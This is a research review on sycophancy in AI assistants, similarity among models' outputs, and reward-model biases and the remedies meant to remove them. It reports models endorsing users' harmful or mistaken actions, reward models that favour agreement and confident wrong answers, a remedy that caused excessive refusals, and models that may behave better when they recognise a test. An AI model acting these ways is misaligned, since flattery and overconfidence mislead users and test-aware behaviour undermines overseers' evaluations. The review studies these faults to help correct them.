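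The most detailed study of sycophancy in released assistants is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven with open weights. They measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, rather than how often it agreed with factual claims. An AI judge labeled each answer, and the rate excludes answers that neither endorsed nor criticized the action.

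In the paper's headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's chart for general advice questions shows differences in percentage points, not the relative increase this wording suggests. People endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

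The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took its human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These people wrote for an audience, and a friend answering in private might be more supportive. The comparison also leaves out most of the models' answers because they took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so a model with an 87% endorsement rate explicitly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all its answers.

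A second dataset had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. This result alone could mean either that the models flatter users or that they are bad at predicting Reddit's verdicts. A third dataset had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these acts, but there were no human answers for comparison.

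### What sycophantic answers do to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the poster, then read an answer that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model instructed to either support or criticize them. The table gives the effect of support compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

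| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, answer credited to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to either outcome. Participants thought less of an answer when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When they wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

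Participants nevertheless rated the supportive answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same assistant again. A reward model trained on ratings like these would probably learn to favor supportive answers. Shapira and colleagues expected the worst case to be when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, and the live chat comes close to that. But no outside raters scored the same conversations, so the experiment can't show whether users favor agreement more than other people do.

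The experiments had no neutral condition either, so it is unclear whether support made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues say that readers often took neutral answers as mild approval.

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Participants enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The default model had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

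### Scores for newer models

Developers have since reported lower sycophancy on their own tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, lists scores for three models that are now old, where lower is better: 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4.0 for the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault of being too discouraging. Such responses would count as progress on a test that measures only agreement.

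These results don't show how much a developer changed its reward model. A better score could come from new fine-tuning examples, a different reward or a system prompt. Lee also describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree was enough to reduce a chatbot's affirmations of delusions by 73.8%.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and tells readers to consider the evidence that the model notices evaluations. This applies to alignment tests in general, but sycophancy tests may be especially easy to spot, because a prompt in which a stranger confidently states a well-known misconception looks like a test question.

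### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of output diversity in released models, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then embedded the answers and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

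The researchers measured repetition within a model by averaging the similarity among its 50 answers to a request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They also compared different models' answers to the same request, and those averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a request, out of a pool of 1,250, came from about eight different models on average.

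A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers about the same subject would score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original study's responses and separated the ideas in two ways.

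| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by an AI labeler | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering the embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style. But ordinary pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. This ratio is only approximate, because the first row comes from a test at a temperature of 2.0 with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and it appears, from Jiang and colleagues' charts, to count averages for each request rather than single pairs.

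Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In responses that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, with the rest spread over many rarer images. These figures still show little variety, since one metaphor dominated.

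Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a hundred people might make the comparison nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use the results.

### Reward models and equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could contribute to this convergence. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, and another 25 judge each of 500 pairs. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges. The scores correlated much less with human ratings on responses that people considered about equally good than they did overall. The correlation also fell when raters disagreed with one another.

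Some of the first drop is unavoidable, because a reward model's scores correlate less with quality when the responses vary less in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random error. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among responses whose quality has a variance of only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are no larger. A similar problem affects responses that divide raters, because the average of 25 conflicting ratings is a less precise measure of what people think.

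For mode collapse, the size of the score gaps matters more than the correlation. Jiang and colleagues report that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, and when β is small, such differences concentrate the policy on one of those responses. But the researchers standardized the scores and didn't train a policy, so we can't calculate how much variety these reward models would remove.

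They do not identify the cause of the convergence. It could come from pretraining data, preference training, memorized text or training on other models' outputs. Supervised fine-tuning, which removed much of the variety in OLMo 3's answers, could also contribute if developers train on answers from the same few teacher models.

### Why field evidence rarely isolates the reward model

Outsiders can measure what a released model does, but they rarely know what its developer rewarded. Cheng and colleagues write that optimizing for user satisfaction "has likely already" made models more eager to please. Their experiments support one step in this argument, that users rate supportive answers highly. They didn't have access to any company's reward model, so they couldn't check whether such a model had learned the same preference or how strongly training had amplified that preference.

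Even the developer may not know what made a model sycophantic if it releases several changes together. The GPT-4o update had at least three, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI tested the changes individually and then all together, which leaves out pairs of changes. None of these tests was designed to measure sycophancy, so they couldn't show whether one change was enough to cause it or whether it took two in combination.

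The web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, so a base model trained on recent web data may flatter users or favor stock phrases before its developer gives it any reward. Comparing checkpoints would then miss the influence of an earlier reward model, as it would with fine-tuning data taken from other developers' models. Jiang and colleagues list contamination from synthetic data as a possible reason models from different companies write alike. The fresher data in the GPT-4o update may also have included chatbot text, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

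A developer could get around most of these obstacles with the method OpenAI used to trace the goblins. It would use each reward signal separately to score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. It could then retrain the model without a signal that favored agreement, keeping the data and all other settings the same. If sycophancy fell by more than it normally varies between training runs, the signal was a cause.

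## Whether tests of a remedy can show that a bias is gone

A developer who finds that a reward favors long answers can subtract that preference from the score. Developers usually then check the corrected reward on recorded responses, where the preference should have disappeared. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that passing this check doesn't show that the remedy worked. A policy trained on the corrected reward writes new responses, and the remedy may have made another fault worse in those.

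Gao and colleagues optimized a proxy that stayed the same, while Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens when a developer edits the proxy to remove a known bias.

### Length and confidence

An invented example shows how a remedy for one feature can change another. Describe each answer to the bread question by its length, confidence and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The developer cares only about accuracy, but the reward model adds up all three:

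r = length + confidence + accuracy

The reference policy's longer answers tend to hedge, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. They also tend to be somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.3), while confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If the features follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, divided by β. For length at β = 1, the shift is 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

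| Average under the optimal policy | Original reward | Length removed from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The remedy shortens the answers, as intended. But their confidence doubles, even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed, and their accuracy falls. Both happen because the reward for length had been favoring long answers, which were also more hedged and more accurate.

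Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. But in the example, confidence would rise by the same 0.5 even if it had no effect on the reward model's score. The rise depends only on how length and confidence vary together in the reference policy's answers.

### What recorded responses leave out

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a remedy by how it changes the trained policy's true quality and other features that the developer considers irrelevant to quality. A remedy succeeds if quality improves and the other features don't change. It is a substitution if another feature changes and quality doesn't improve, and an overcorrection if quality falls and the other features don't change. If nothing changes, the remedy had no effect.

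The same remedy can produce any of these results, depending on the reference policy. In the table, the reward is the same as in the example, and only the two correlations vary.

| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
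| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Suppose the developer checks the remedy on recorded responses from other models and finds that the reward's weight on length has dropped from 1 to 0, with the other weights unchanged. The result is the same for every row of the table, because the rows share the same recorded responses, features, true quality and versions of the reward, and differ only in the policy that the developer is about to train. Any other score computed from the recorded responses must also be the same in every row, no matter how many responses or features the benchmark includes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a similar set of reference policies.

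The proof doesn't cover a developer who runs the check on responses from the reference policy. That developer can estimate the optimal policies for the old and new rewards without training either, by weighting each response by e^(r/β) under each reward. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but note that the estimate is unreliable when the optimal policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

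They also prove that measuring quality and the other features in both trained policies is enough to tell the results apart. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the results. In practice, though, nobody can measure true quality directly, and the developer has to decide which features are irrelevant to it.

The paper's definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, because it counts a change in either direction. If long answers were more confident, removing the reward for length would make the policy less confident. This would still count as a substitution if accuracy did not improve.

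Testing a remedy on recorded responses can mislead in two other ways. If the remedy halves every score, the reward model ranks responses as before, but the optimal policy changes as if β had doubled. The choice of recorded responses can also change the correction. In one simulation, the reward included the square of length. When the recorded responses were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the estimated weight on length fell from 1.0 to −1.4, and the remedy raised true quality instead of lowering it.

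### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They tested the resulting policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer and states how likely the answer is to be correct.

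| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers changed after "Are you sure?" | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, responses became 17% shorter and MMLU accuracy held, so a developer who checked only these two measures would have called the remedy a success. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a right answer when challenged, did not change significantly.

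Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the larger penalty. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4, so the gap widened mainly because the policy became less accurate.

The runs without a penalty kept their accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. Whether the reward model's preference for confident answers contributed is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues infer that it did from other studies, and didn't check whether the reward model favored confidence in the trained policy's responses. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help test this. If confidence rose just as much, the explanation would be that short answers are more confident, as in the invented example. The researchers also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy too, although they consider that explanation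 unlikely.

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Training also cut responses off at 256 tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover the very long answers that developers most want to prevent. The size of the damage is also uncertain, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty of 29% to 52%. Sampling error from using 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points either way, so most of that width must come from differences between seeds. At the smaller penalty, the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error.

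Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In that test, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. This result makes it more plausible that length penalties have side effects in other models, but the side effect was different, and the earlier test didn't compare refusals with those of an unpenalized policy.

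### Biases that remain in reward models

Substitution can occur only when a reward has more than one bias, and current reward models have several. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

A test for length bias compared wrong answers to math problems with right answers in two versions, one of about 170 words and one padded to about 480. The older reward model favored the padded answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and appear to have overcorrected.

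All five reward models penalized expressions of doubt. When a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at ranking it above wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. They also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then had the user suggest an answer and recorded how often the reward model gave that answer the highest score.

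| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |

Lamparth and colleagues used the Skywork-Llama model for their training experiment. The reward models also favored or penalized text resembling the output of particular language models. These correlations were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

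### Removing a bias from the internal representation

Fein and colleagues try to remove a bias without retraining, by editing the vector of activations h from which the reward model computes its score. To find the direction for hedging, they average h over answers that begin with an expression of doubt, subtract the average over the same answers without it, and scale the difference to length 1. Calling this direction p, the edited vector is

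h − (p · h) p

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h = 2 and the edited vector is h − 2p = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with p is zero, so it has no component along the hedging direction. The reward model computes its score from this edited vector.

This reduced the biases for length and against hedging and, for several of the reward models, a bias toward answers in certain positions in a list. When they removed all three, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark of recorded responses, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They had decided to accept a loss of up to 5 points, a generous margin, since the five best reward models on the benchmark differ by about that much.

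The right amount of editing depended on the reward model. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between correctness and the level of confidence that each reward model favored. Removing the direction completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Skywork-Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama, where the direction evidently carried useful information about which answers were right.

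The method failed for sycophancy because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the correct one, so a direction that represents agreement also carries information about correctness. The agreement penalty that Papadatos and Freedman tested avoided this conflict because their prompts asked for comments on poems, where no answer was correct.

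### Two published remedies tested again

Lamparth and colleagues tested this editing method and a published calibration method on the same five reward models. The calibration method fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts it from the scores. They used each corrected reward to choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In the four newer reward models, shorter answers to the same prompt now tended to score higher.

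Differences between prompts can explain this. Suppose requests for recipes get long answers with high scores, while yes-or-no questions get short answers with low scores. Length and score would then be correlated overall, even if length had no effect on how the reward model scored different answers to the same question. Subtracting the overall trend would introduce a penalty on longer answers to each question.

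The effect on quality was mixed and mostly small. Responses chosen with the calibrated reward won 48.2% to 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons against those chosen with the original reward. They did significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. On grade-school math, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

The editing method reduced the correlation within prompts on both tasks. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI one. Average accuracy on math rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from the older DeBERTa model. Fein and Lamparth helped write both papers, so a test by independent researchers would be more convincing. Neither method's test measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen responses, so the declines could mean that one bias replaced another or that a method overcorrected.

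### Thirty remedies and a link to sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published remedies for reward bias, most of them aimed at length. None reported enough evidence to certify success by their definition:

- For 5 remedies, quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test.
- For 12, quality improved in a trained policy or in selected responses, but the researchers didn't report changes across a stated list of other features.
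- For 13, nobody had isolated the remedy's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

No paper in the review measured whether a policy became more confident. After one remedy reweighted preference data to reduce several biases, the reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. The remedy's developers traced the drop to the lower weight it gave pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

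The review shows that evidence is missing, not that the remedies failed. Most of the papers predate the definition the reviewers used to judge them. A remedy that clearly improves quality may also be worth using even if it changes other features. The reviewers also counted ensembles of reward models, which don't target any single bias, so the definition fits them only loosely.

Length penalties could plausibly also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts from Cheng and colleagues' dataset in which the poster was in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When they instead measured endorsement by a verdict that each model gave in a separate query, they found no reliable link with length.

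A reward for shorter answers might therefore favor endorsement. But the link between brevity and endorsement is only a correlation. It may exist because criticism takes longer to explain than approval, so shortening a critical answer wouldn't necessarily make it an endorsement. Sycophancy did not increase in the training experiment, although the experiment tested factual answers under challenge, not advice about personal conflicts.

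### What better checks would cost

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a remedy by comparing what a policy produces with the original reward and with the corrected one, using either best-of-n or a short training run. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and report how much the remedy changed the spread of scores. They should also repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

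The paper doesn't give hours or prices, but its experiments needed only API access and single rented GPUs. A test with two reference policies, two versions of the reward and four seeds would require 16 training runs, compared with 12 in the length experiment. The paper also recommends checking whether the remedy would have helped at partial strength if quality falls at full strength. Testing three intermediate strengths would add 24 runs.

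Best-of-n takes far less compute because the developer can score the same responses with both rewards. Sampling 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from two reference policies would produce about 65,000 responses. At the rate of the ensemble experiments described earlier, generating and scoring them would take about four GPU-hours with similarly small models. But best-of-64 moves the policy only a short way from the reference (a KL divergence of about 3.2), so it could miss a side effect that appears under stronger optimization.

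TriviaQA has an answer key, but measuring the quality of advice and stories requires human raters or an AI judge that doesn't share the reward's biases. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is within the margin of error, so an experiment with fewer seeds, and therefore more noise, is more likely to find that no other feature changed. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a change would matter. Tracking many features creates the opposite problem, which is finding changes that aren't real. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

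Another option is to correct several biases together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that treating all five of the biases it studies gives the best overall balance between two chat benchmarks, though not the top score on every measure. However, *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that existing methods for editing a trained reward model correct only biases that the developer has specified in advance. Tests, similarly, detect only the biases they are designed to measure. For example, tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would not have revealed the uniform story arcs that appeared after diversity training.
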